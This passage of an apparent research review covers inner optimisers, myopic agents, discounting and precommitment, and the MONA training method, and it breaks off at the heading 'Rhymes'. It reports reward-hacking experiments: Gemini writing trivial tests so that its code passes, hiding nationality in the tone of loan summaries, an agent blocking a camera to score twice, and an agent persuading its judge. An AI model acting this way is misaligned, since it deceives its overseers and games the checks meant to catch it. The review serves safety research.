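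Suppose a program learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things score equally well, so training doesn't favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second program will head skilfully for the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children.

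Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner optimiser" for a trained network that itself works by searching, and they warn against assuming it is a smaller agent inside the network. The larger system is then the training process and the network together. Training can correct the inner objective while it continues, but once it stops, the network's choices depend on the inner objective alone.

### When search pays

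A network can do well without searching if training has already given it good habits for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when this becomes impractical. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. It can spend f(x) of them to build a search that supplies x bits in whichever situation arises, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

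(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. Using all of P for search supplies 50 bits in each situation, however many situations there are. Using it all for habits supplies 100 bits in each of 10 situations, but only 1 bit in each of 1,000. In this example, search supplies more than habits whenever there are more than 20 situations.

The model exaggerates the advantage if situations have something in common, because a habit learned in one then helps in others. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it does fit their examples. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, whereas the best programs for chess and Go search through possible moves.

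A bias towards simple programs can also favour search. The list of turns through one long maze may be longer than a general maze-solving program, so training might find the general program even if it used only that maze. Memory makes search easier by letting a network carry unfinished calculations forward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may help too, since a network that can work out how someone else pursues a goal could reuse the same computation to make its own choices.

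Other conditions make a network less likely to learn to search. A penalty on computing time favours simple fixed rules, and so does a narrow range of tasks. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its pieces are in place. Learning to search also improves performance less if engineers have already built a search into the program.

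Demski's free-rider argument offers little protection here, because *Partial Agency* makes an exception for cases where the inner optimiser is the only part that knows how to exploit what it has set up. Most of the reinforcement then goes to the inner optimiser and strengthens it further.

In the same post, Demski points out that an inner optimiser need not have a long time horizon. It could search hard for the best answer to the current question and have no goals beyond it. So we could find a search process inside a network and still not know its objective.

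### Plans in a Sokoban network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Most of the evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

The network that researchers have studied most closely learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Its designers at DeepMind found that it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, and took this as a sign that it was planning.

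Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's internal activity. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict from that activity which way the network would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes usually joined up to form a route from a box to a target. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

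They then edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They changed the network's activity by adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| What the edit changed | Success with learned patterns | Success with random patterns |
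|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The edits show that the network uses the plan to choose its moves, which a probe alone could not establish. The plans also became readable around the point in training when extra thinking time began to help.

### From plans to search

A plan could come from habit, as when a driver takes the usual way home without considering another road. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues therefore distinguish having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which is generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In their version of the network, a probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the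 network held several plans at once or gave each a value, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

Two of their observations still suggest that the network was pursuing a goal. When they forced a poor plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead. It also sometimes walked in circles before a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times, whereas a network following a fixed habit would gain nothing from the delay.

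A year later, several of the same researchers took the network apart in more detail. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that it stores its plan in grids of numbers laid over the board. These are the "path channels" of the title, which have nothing to do with channels of influence. In a grid for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Planning works roughly as follows:

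1. The network places high numbers next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned connections extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

When the researchers cut the connections between the grids for "down" and "right", two equally good routes for one box both stayed active. Erasing the network's memory at each step in the 59 grids that held paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. The number of grids doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path grids still caused a 41.3% drop. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks the researchers trained separately.

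The paper concludes that the network is an inner optimiser whose objective differs slightly from the base objective. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path grids do not record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route connects to the target sooner and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer route. The mismatch does little harm, because a 10-step detour reduces the reward by 1 point, while finishing a level adds 10.

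### An agent or only a search?

These results are strong evidence that training can produce a search process that nobody designed. The competing routes are the simultaneous alternatives that the 2024 study failed to find. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. A route's strength depends on whether it reaches a target, but also on how early it connected and on fixed biases in the network, so the comparison is cruder than choosing the plan with the highest value.

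The agent here is the whole network. It tries to solve levels, changes its plans when they fail, and in Bush and colleagues' tests could replan when walls appeared or vanished during play. By the causal criterion this is only partial adaptation, because the connections that extend paths have the game's rules built in. If boxes moved the opposite way when pushed, the network would presumably keep planning by the old rules until someone retrained it.

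The agent uses the path grids inside its network to search. No experiment has found these grids working against the rest of the network in the way that a selfish gene works against its organism or a purchasing department against its firm. The findings therefore support Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a trained network can be an optimiser, but they do not show that a separate agent can arise inside such a network.

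Other networks show evidence of search without being much like agents. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead to later moves, but Bush and colleagues note that this work did not examine whether the network could plan more generally. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that some networks similar to language models use a learned form of optimisation to fit a line to the examples in their input. Such a network has the inner objective of making its error small, but it takes no actions to achieve it.

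The Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead within a level, but each level was a separate episode, so training did not reward planning for the next one.

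## Would an agent with a short horizon choose to keep it?

The Sokoban network could not choose how far ahead it looked. But a person can sign up for a savings plan, and a program that can edit its own code could change its discount factor. Whether an agent would make such a change depends on how it values the results under its current horizon.

### One choice for three agents

An agent can take a reward of 6 at time 1 or wait and receive 10 at time 2. At time 0, it can think about the choice and give up some reward to bind itself to one of the options.

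Three agents face this choice. The "steady" agent discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.5. The "wavering" agent gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later, however far off. The "myopic" agent counts only the present step's reward.

| Agent | The 6, valued at time 0 | The 10, valued at time 0 | The 6 and the 10, valued at time 1 | Most it would pay at time 0 to make itself wait |
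|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 2.5 | 6 and 5 | Nothing |
| Wavering | 3 | 5 | 6 and 5 | 2 |
| Myopic | 0 | 0 | 6 and 0 | Nothing |

All three agents take the 6 at time 1 if nothing stops them, but only the wavering agent wants to prevent this in advance. The steady agent would rather keep its short horizon. If it were made patient, its later self would wait for the 10. At time 0, the steady agent values the 10 at 2.5 and the 6 at 3, so it would give up to 0.5 of that value to avoid the change.

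The myopic agent has no reason to seek or resist a longer horizon. It would accept a permanent change to its objective in return for a reward of 0.01 at time 0, so anyone able to offer that reward could lengthen its horizon.

So a short horizon alone does not give an agent a motive to change. The wavering agent has a motive because its ranking of the same two rewards changes as they come closer.

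This fits poorly with Demski's test, which is whether a single set of weights can serve all of an agent's decisions. The wavering agent fails it, but so does the myopic agent, which never reverses a preference and only goes from having none at time 0 to having one at time 1. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.001 is almost identical to the myopic agent, yet it passes. It values the two rewards at 0.006 and 0.00001 at time 0, and prefers the reward of 6 at both times. To predict whether an agent would change itself, it is more useful to check whether its preferences reverse than whether one set of weights fits them all.

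### Changing preferences

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when, if nothing unexpected happens, people will stick to the plan that seems best to them today. He separated two reasons for giving a date extra weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is her birthday, or because the date is close. Only the second reason changes in strength as time passes. Strotz proved that if weights depend on closeness, people in general keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

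Weighting outcomes by their calendar date never causes an agent's preferences to reverse, but it can give the agent a strange objective that few people would defend. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than one with anaesthetic next Monday. He holds this preference both beforehand and afterwards, so he has no reason to bind himself. Podgorski finds the attitude intuitively defective, though it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

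The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people and animals typically discount future rewards hyperbolically. In the simplest form, the value of a reward is its size divided by 1 plus the delay. At time 0, the reward of 6 is worth 6/2 = 3 and the reward of 10 is worth 10/3, or about 3.3. At time 1 they are worth 6 and 5, so this agent's preference also switches. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons usually pecked a key for a little food at once instead of waiting a few seconds for more. Some of them learned to peck a different key earlier, whose only effect was to remove the temptation. An agent may therefore learn to restrict its own later choices without understanding how it discounts.

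Strotz described two responses for people who know they waver, one of which is precommitment. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, since a commitment also rules out choices they may later need.

The other response is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will follow. Suppose the wavering agent can also take 4 at time 0 and give up the later choice. If it trusts its plan to wait for the 10, which is worth 5 to it at time 0, it refuses the 4. At time 1 it then takes the 6, which was worth only 3 to it at time 0. A consistent planner foresees this and takes the 4.

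Foresight also protects the agent from a trader who sells it a binding contract for 1 at time 0, then a release from that contract for 0.5 at time 1. An agent that expects the contract to hold buys both. It has then paid twice for the 6 it could have had for free, and it is worse off at both times. If it foresees the second offer, it rejects the contract.

Even when an agent wants to bind itself, it may not want a longer horizon. The wavering agent wants its later selves to weigh times 1 and 2 equally, but still wants time 0 to count twice as much as either. Strotz saw the same pattern in people who resolve to save more, starting next month. The manager who counts only the current month and the next two is a more extreme case. If she binds herself in January to take the $1,000 in March, she gives up the $10,000 in April because she doesn't yet count that month.

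Demski doubted his conjecture about full agency because many systems have a reason to make themselves more consistent. The manager's case weakens that doubt, since an agent can become consistent by locking in a narrow objective. Strotz also noted that an inconsistent planner may behave more cautiously than a consistent one who discounts more steeply.

### Blackwell optimality

At time 1, an exponential discounter compares 6 with 10γ. It takes the 6 if γ is below 0.6 and waits for the 10 if γ is above 0.6. More patience above that threshold doesn't change the choice, so agents with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.99 both wait.

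The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that this holds for any decision problem with finitely many states and actions. Each such problem has a threshold below 1 and a single policy, called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for every discount factor between the threshold and 1. The same idea also settles the earlier comparison between rewards of 1 and 2 at every step forever. Both totals are infinite, but the rewards of 2 are better for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

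In a finite problem, an agent can discount the future and still act as a perfectly patient agent would. Such an agent would have little reason to resist becoming more patient, since its choices would stay the same. But the discount factor this requires depends on the problem. If the 10 comes ten steps after the 6, the agent waits only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.6, which means a factor above about 0.95. If it comes a hundred steps later, the factor must be above about 0.995. No single factor below 1 is high enough for every finite problem.

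With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by 1 at every step until the agent takes it. The best time to take it is after about 10 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and after about 100 with a factor of 0.99. As the factor approaches 1, the best time gets later without bound. In the limit, the agent waits forever and earns nothing, so the limit of no discounting doesn't always give an agent a sensible policy.

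### Patient traders

An agent content with its short horizon may still lose out to others. Suppose the steady agent owns a machine that will produce 1 at every future step. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values the machine at 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1. A patient agent with a factor of 0.9 values the same machine at 9. If the patient agent offers 2, the steady agent sells. Two steps later, the patient agent has earned back the price and still owns the machine.

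The pressure on impatient agents here comes from selection, although *Partial Agency* treats this kind of trade as a money pump. If agents need wealth to survive, grow or copy themselves, patient agents will gradually replace impatient ones, even if the impatient ones are satisfied with their choices.

This pressure is weaker on agents that can't trade away their future resources. If head office gives the purchasing department a new budget every January, the department can waste this year's money but can't trade away next year's. A sub-agent with a short horizon can then last as long as the larger agent keeps supplying it.

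### Bargaining between moments

Ainslie explains willpower as bargaining among a person's successive selves. Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 one step later comes up twice, and the wavering agent believes that whatever it does the first time, it will do again. When it first chooses, taking the 6 both times is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to it and waiting both times is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so it waits. It waits only because it fears setting a precedent, so if it can convince itself that today is an exception, it will take the 6.

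The other two agents gain nothing from this kind of bargain. The steady agent prefers the 6 to the 10 in each choice, so adding choices only strengthens its preference. The myopic agent gives the second choice no weight.

A strictly myopic agent may still behave as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by Hubinger and a co-author, returns to the button that gives 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. If every episode's agent presses it, each one after the first ends up with −9, whereas each would get 0 if none pressed it. Every agent after the first would therefore gain 9 from a deal in which each refrains if the one before it refrained.

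But by the time an agent chooses, the previous episode is over, and the agent can't affect it. The deal works only if the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, as in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. It may then refrain from pressing the button, because that would be evidence that its predecessor also refrained and that it has not already lost 10. An agent that knows it is in the first episode has no such reason to refrain, so it presses the button.

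Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, instead of from the next one. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in might already be past the thousandth, and would then lose the 10 points itself. If it thinks the chance of this is above 10%, it does better not to press.

The agent's objective is unchanged in both cases, but an observer would probably conclude that it had a long horizon. Demski saw this as a problem for his whole account of myopia. If an agent can make deals with itself across time, it can take the Pareto improvements that a myopic agent is supposed to refuse.

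Hubinger and his co-author suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision theory. An agent using it would betray its own copies, break deals of this kind and always assume it knew which episode it was in. It would never become or build a different sort of agent. Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions but fails the last one, because agents that use it can often do better by adopting another theory. This failure should matter less for a strictly myopic agent, which would have a reason to rebuild itself only if the benefit came in the same episode.

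### Newcomb problems far apart

The steady agent never wants to bind itself in the choice between 6 and 10. Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which even an exponential discounter wants to. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Demski's version, the predictor knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does.

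A learning agent has to try both options at random from time to time. The predictor can't foresee these random trials, so the closed box is equally likely to be full whichever option the agent tries. In these trials, taking both boxes therefore always pays $1,000 more, so the agent learns to take both. The predictor comes to expect this and leaves the closed box empty from then on.

If the problem keeps coming up, the agent may leave the $1,000 to protect its reputation. Suppose that whenever it takes one box, the predictor fills the closed box next time. The agent then gives up $1,000 today for $1,000,000 later. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worthwhile if the next problem is at most 65 steps away. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 687 steps. Even a very patient agent, if it discounts at all, will lack enough reputational reason to leave the $1,000 when the problems are far enough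 apart.

Before the problem arrives, though, the agent would rather commit to taking one box. Suppose the next problem is 100 steps away, and the agent can make a binding commitment that the predictor will know about. At step 100, it will receive $1,000,000 if it has committed to taking one box, and $1,000 if it is going to take both. Both sums arrive at the same time, so discounting shrinks them equally and the agent still prefers the larger one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it would pay about $26 now to make the commitment. Without a commitment, the agent takes both boxes at step 100, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

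Strotz's theorem doesn't rule out this reversal, because it applies only when a plan's results don't depend on predictions about the planner. An agent that discounts at a constant rate therefore stays consistent only where others don't respond to predictions of its choices. The strictly myopic agent again has no motive to commit, because the money arrives in a later step.

Demski left open how to interpret the case. The agent may be correctly following an objective that puts the present first. Or its decision theory may be flawed, and a discounting agent should still be able to get the $1,000,000.

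### Moments and lives

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that reverses its preferences has made a mistake. Hedden holds in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a moment. On his view, what she ought to believe depends directly only on her state of mind at that time, and she should treat her beliefs about her earlier and later selves like her beliefs about other people. He imagines a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. He argues that to work out what each duplicate should believe, we need to know its evidence but not whether it is the same person as the traveller.

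In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) applies this approach to action, arguing that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions she can make at that moment. A sequence of decisions spread over years is not one of her options, so it can't be irrational, even if she would always have preferred a different sequence.

Hedden's example of such a sequence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 will inherit $100,000 at 60, when he expects to be right-wing. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other. But the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep all the money than give it away like this. Hedden compares the nobleman's two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. When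 two prisoners betray each other, people don't usually conclude that the pair is irrational.

On this view, none of the three agents makes a mistake by taking the 6. At time 0, the wavering agent should give up as much as 2 to bind itself, as it might to restrain someone else. If it can't bind itself, it should take the 6 at time 1. Hedden allows that a person who can't control her later choices may lack an ability that rationality requires, but he doesn't think this shows that anything is wrong with her preferences.

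In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni adds that intending to do something does not bind an agent to do it. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an earlier self may intend to take only one box. The later self can see the money in both and gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. An earlier self that wanted a different result should have found a way to enforce it. DiGiovanni thinks everyday resolutions work better because the later self usually has its own reasons to keep them. For example, someone who has made the effort to get to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home.

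Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a related view, the present-aim theory, which holds that people have most reason to do whatever best achieves their present aims. The rival self-interest theory requires people to care equally about every part of their lives. Parfit objected that the self-interest theory lets someone ask "Why should I care about other people?" but not "Why should I care now about what I will want later?"

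The present-aim theory also supports taking the 6 in all three cases, if the agents care only about the rewards. But if the wavering agent also cares at time 1 about keeping its plans, and values this at more than 1, it has most reason to wait. Parfit took seriously a version of the theory in which some aims are irrational in themselves. A defender of that version could criticise the myopic agent for not caring about time 2, though this would be an objection to its aims and not to any inconsistency.

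Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard give unity over time a larger role. Bratman points out that people settle on partial plans and fill in the details later, which works only if they don't reconsider everything at each step. On this view, a wavering agent that decided at time 0 to wait would have some reason at time 1 to keep to its decision. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, the requirement to fill in one's partial plans. A review of *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden's later book, gives the example of a university degree, which takes years of courses and a stable commitment to a subject.

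Podgorski (2016) also defends requirements on processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden replied that such requirements may exist, provided they derive from more basic ones about single moments. A student who still wants her degree each morning and remembers why she chose chemistry has a reason to continue, and that seems enough to explain her case. The same explanation doesn't work for the wavering agent, whose reasons at time 1 favour the 6 unless its earlier decision is itself a reason.

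Korsgaard argues that almost every action takes time, so people must identify with their later selves to act at all. This argument is a more serious challenge to the myopic agent. Suppose an agent must make an effort at time 0, which lowers its reward by 0.1, to have the choice between 6 and 10 at time 1. The steady and wavering agents make the effort. The myopic agent doesn't, because the effort brings no reward at time 0, so it doesn't even get the 6.

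The steady agent meets the demand for unity despite its short horizon. It makes plans and carries them out, even though it values a reward ten steps away at only a thousandth of its full value. Not every myopic agent needs the help of its later selves, either. A predictor that receives a question, answers it and gets its score within one step can do everything its objective requires without a plan for the next question.

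## Do AI systems trained on short horizons act on short horizons?

Suppose a firm pays its buyers a bonus every evening for that day's orders. If the bonus depends on the day's prices, the buyers will probably learn to buy whatever is cheapest. If it depends on an experienced manager's opinion of how each order will serve the firm over the coming year, they will learn to order with the year in mind. The buyers are paid daily in both cases, but they plan further ahead in the second.

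The same distinction applies to AI systems. The horizon of the training signal is how long after an action a reward can still reinforce it. The learned horizon is how far ahead the trained system accounts for consequences when it acts. Demski's argument that learning favours narrow agents starts from the training signal, and experiments can test how closely the learned behaviour follows that signal.

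### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous move | Betray now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayed | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Betraying always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always betrays therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, a strictly myopic agent should betray every time.

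With a plain policy-gradient method, the agent did learn to betray. The researchers then added population-based training, which DeepMind also used in its capture-the-flag system. An outer learning process regularly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often came to cooperate, although each one's own training still had γ = 0. Cooperating at one step raises the reward at the next, so cooperators did better when the outer process compared learners.

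A prediction task gave similar results. The program had to forecast two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best forecast for each was 0. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training kept the forecast near 0, but population-based training often raised it.

These results fit Demski's account of free riders. Each learner in the population had its own copy of the game, so no rival shared the benefits of its cooperation. When the researchers moved every learner to a different copy at each step, the benefits went to the next learner to arrive, and cooperation fell almost to the level of the plain learners. It still reached 20% in one setting, with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

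A learner can also fail the test without any outer process. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so it usually betrays after an earlier betrayal, when the reward is −0.5, and cooperates after earlier cooperation, when the reward is 0. Cooperation can then look as good as betrayal. A biased average is therefore enough to produce the same behaviour as in the button example, where the agent refrained from pressing because refraining was evidence about its predecessor.

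These learners are tiny, and the policy-gradient player consists of a single number. The experiments show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't show how often larger systems would behave non-myopically. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. It did not increase the drift among programs with less than 60% accuracy. Moving learners between copies had worked in the two simple tests, but it did not solve the problem in the news simulation.

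### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In the second bonus scheme, the buyers look ahead because the manager does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training AI systems this way. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted sum of its present and later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

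rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need two or more steps, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. Under MONA, a reward for the second step can't reinforce the first.

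Farquhar and colleagues tried this on three tasks. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave both training methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether a reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

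In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had little disposable income left. Changing the nationality on the applications sharply lowered this model's score but not the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without knowing nationality.

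The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. A MONA agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

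A fourth task was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have profited by taking turns winning at low prices. They tried this during ordinary training but did not settle on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

MONA doesn't stop hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that the agent keeps an incentive to influence its present approval, for instance by persuading a human judge that a bad action is good. The agent loses only the incentive to influence later states and rewards.

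### When a program learns to approve

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's judgement came from the exact value of each action under the intended behaviour. A real overseer would have to estimate that value. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the exact values with a learned judge.

Heath first confirmed the original comparison by checking results that the MONA team had released, without repeating the training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with perfect approval ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath also reran a simpler version of the task, in which a program computes the agent's best actions directly.

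The learned judge consisted of two programs. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The agent's approval was the difference between the two. In the best run the agent again never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task.

That is a large loss of performance, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it the learned judge caused. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that the lack of hacking may result from the same weakness, since an agent that can't get one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the hacking back.

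### The overseer's foresight

Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues show how much of MONA's performance can come from the overseer. If the approval equals the total later reward expected under the best possible policy, the one-step agent chooses as well as an agent with a full horizon. If the approval is based on an expert's policy instead, the agent earns at least as much as the expert on average. In both cases, the agent compares only the scores of its present actions.

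Like MONA, Self-AIXI and actor-critic methods choose one action at a time using an estimate of later reward. But a critic learns its estimates from what happens after each action, and MONA's overseer must not use those results.

The researchers tested breaking this rule in the loan task. They had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The hack returned, even though the agent's training rule had not changed. The summaries again began to convey nationality through their tone, because the fixed model responded to that tone.

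Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers. The safest one asks whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world, adds up the rewards and gives the total as its approval, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that looks one step ahead can therefore behave like either a narrow agent or a full-horizon agent, depending on how its overseer determines approval.

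So MONA's narrow agent is stable under further training only while it is part of a larger system that keeps its overseer from rewarding results. Together, the agent and overseer have a long horizon. After training, the agent can keep its learned habits without the overseer, just as experienced buyers might keep ordering sensibly after their manager retires. But if conditions change and the buyers are retrained with a bonus only for low prices, the training would reward cheap orders again.

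An agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

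### How later words train earlier computation

A language model that learns from existing text gets a separate score for each prediction of the next word, or more exactly the next token, which may be part of a word. This looks like strict myopia, but most such models are transformers, and in a transformer the separate scores still interact. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a set of internal numbers, and it can read those numbers again at every later position. Training adjusts the computation at position i according to

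effect on the error at i + effect on the error at i + 1 + effect on the error at i + 2 + …

If some calculation at the third word helps only with the seventh, training will strengthen it.

The text stays fixed during this training, so a strange guess at the third word can't make the seventh easier to predict. Training therefore rewards the model for using its internal numbers to prepare for later words, but not for using its choice of words to do so. Each text is like an episode, much as a game is for a chess program.

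In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways earlier computation could help later predictions. In pre-caching, a model calculates something that is useless now because it will be useful later. With breadcrumbs, the numbers that are most useful now also happen to help later. To separate these, they trained some models with a stop-gradient that deletes every term in the sum above except the first. Such a model can still read its earlier numbers, but training never shapes those numbers for later use.

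The first experiment used a made-up task in which the model sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous inputs and add up the results. An ordinary two-layer transformer calculated the function for each input as it arrived, stored the result and added the results up later. In one version of the task its error was 0.003, while the model with the stop-gradient had an error of 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26. So transformers do learn to prepare for later positions when a task requires it.

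Ordinary English required much less of this. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, a small language model, and measured the average error of their predictions:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Stop-gradient between positions | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier text reduced the error by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 with the stop-gradient, so about 94% of the benefit came without any training to prepare for later words. The ordinary model also lost little accuracy on the next word by preparing for later ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict only the next word from the first model's stored numbers, its error was just 0.02 lower. In another experiment, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and stop-gradient training grew with model size.

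### "An accountant"

These measurements show how much preparation helps, but not what a model prepares. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling preparation planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words before it.

In their simplest test, the model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Among Qwen-3 models, the smallest always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers switched off the internal features for "accountant", "an" became less likely. When they amplified such features in cases that models had got wrong, "an" became more likely, even in some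 of the smaller models.

This meets both conditions, but it doesn't require a horizon longer than one word. The model needs to anticipate "accountant" to predict "an", so the preparation helps with the very next word. In Wu and colleagues' terms, it could be a breadcrumb.

### Rhymes

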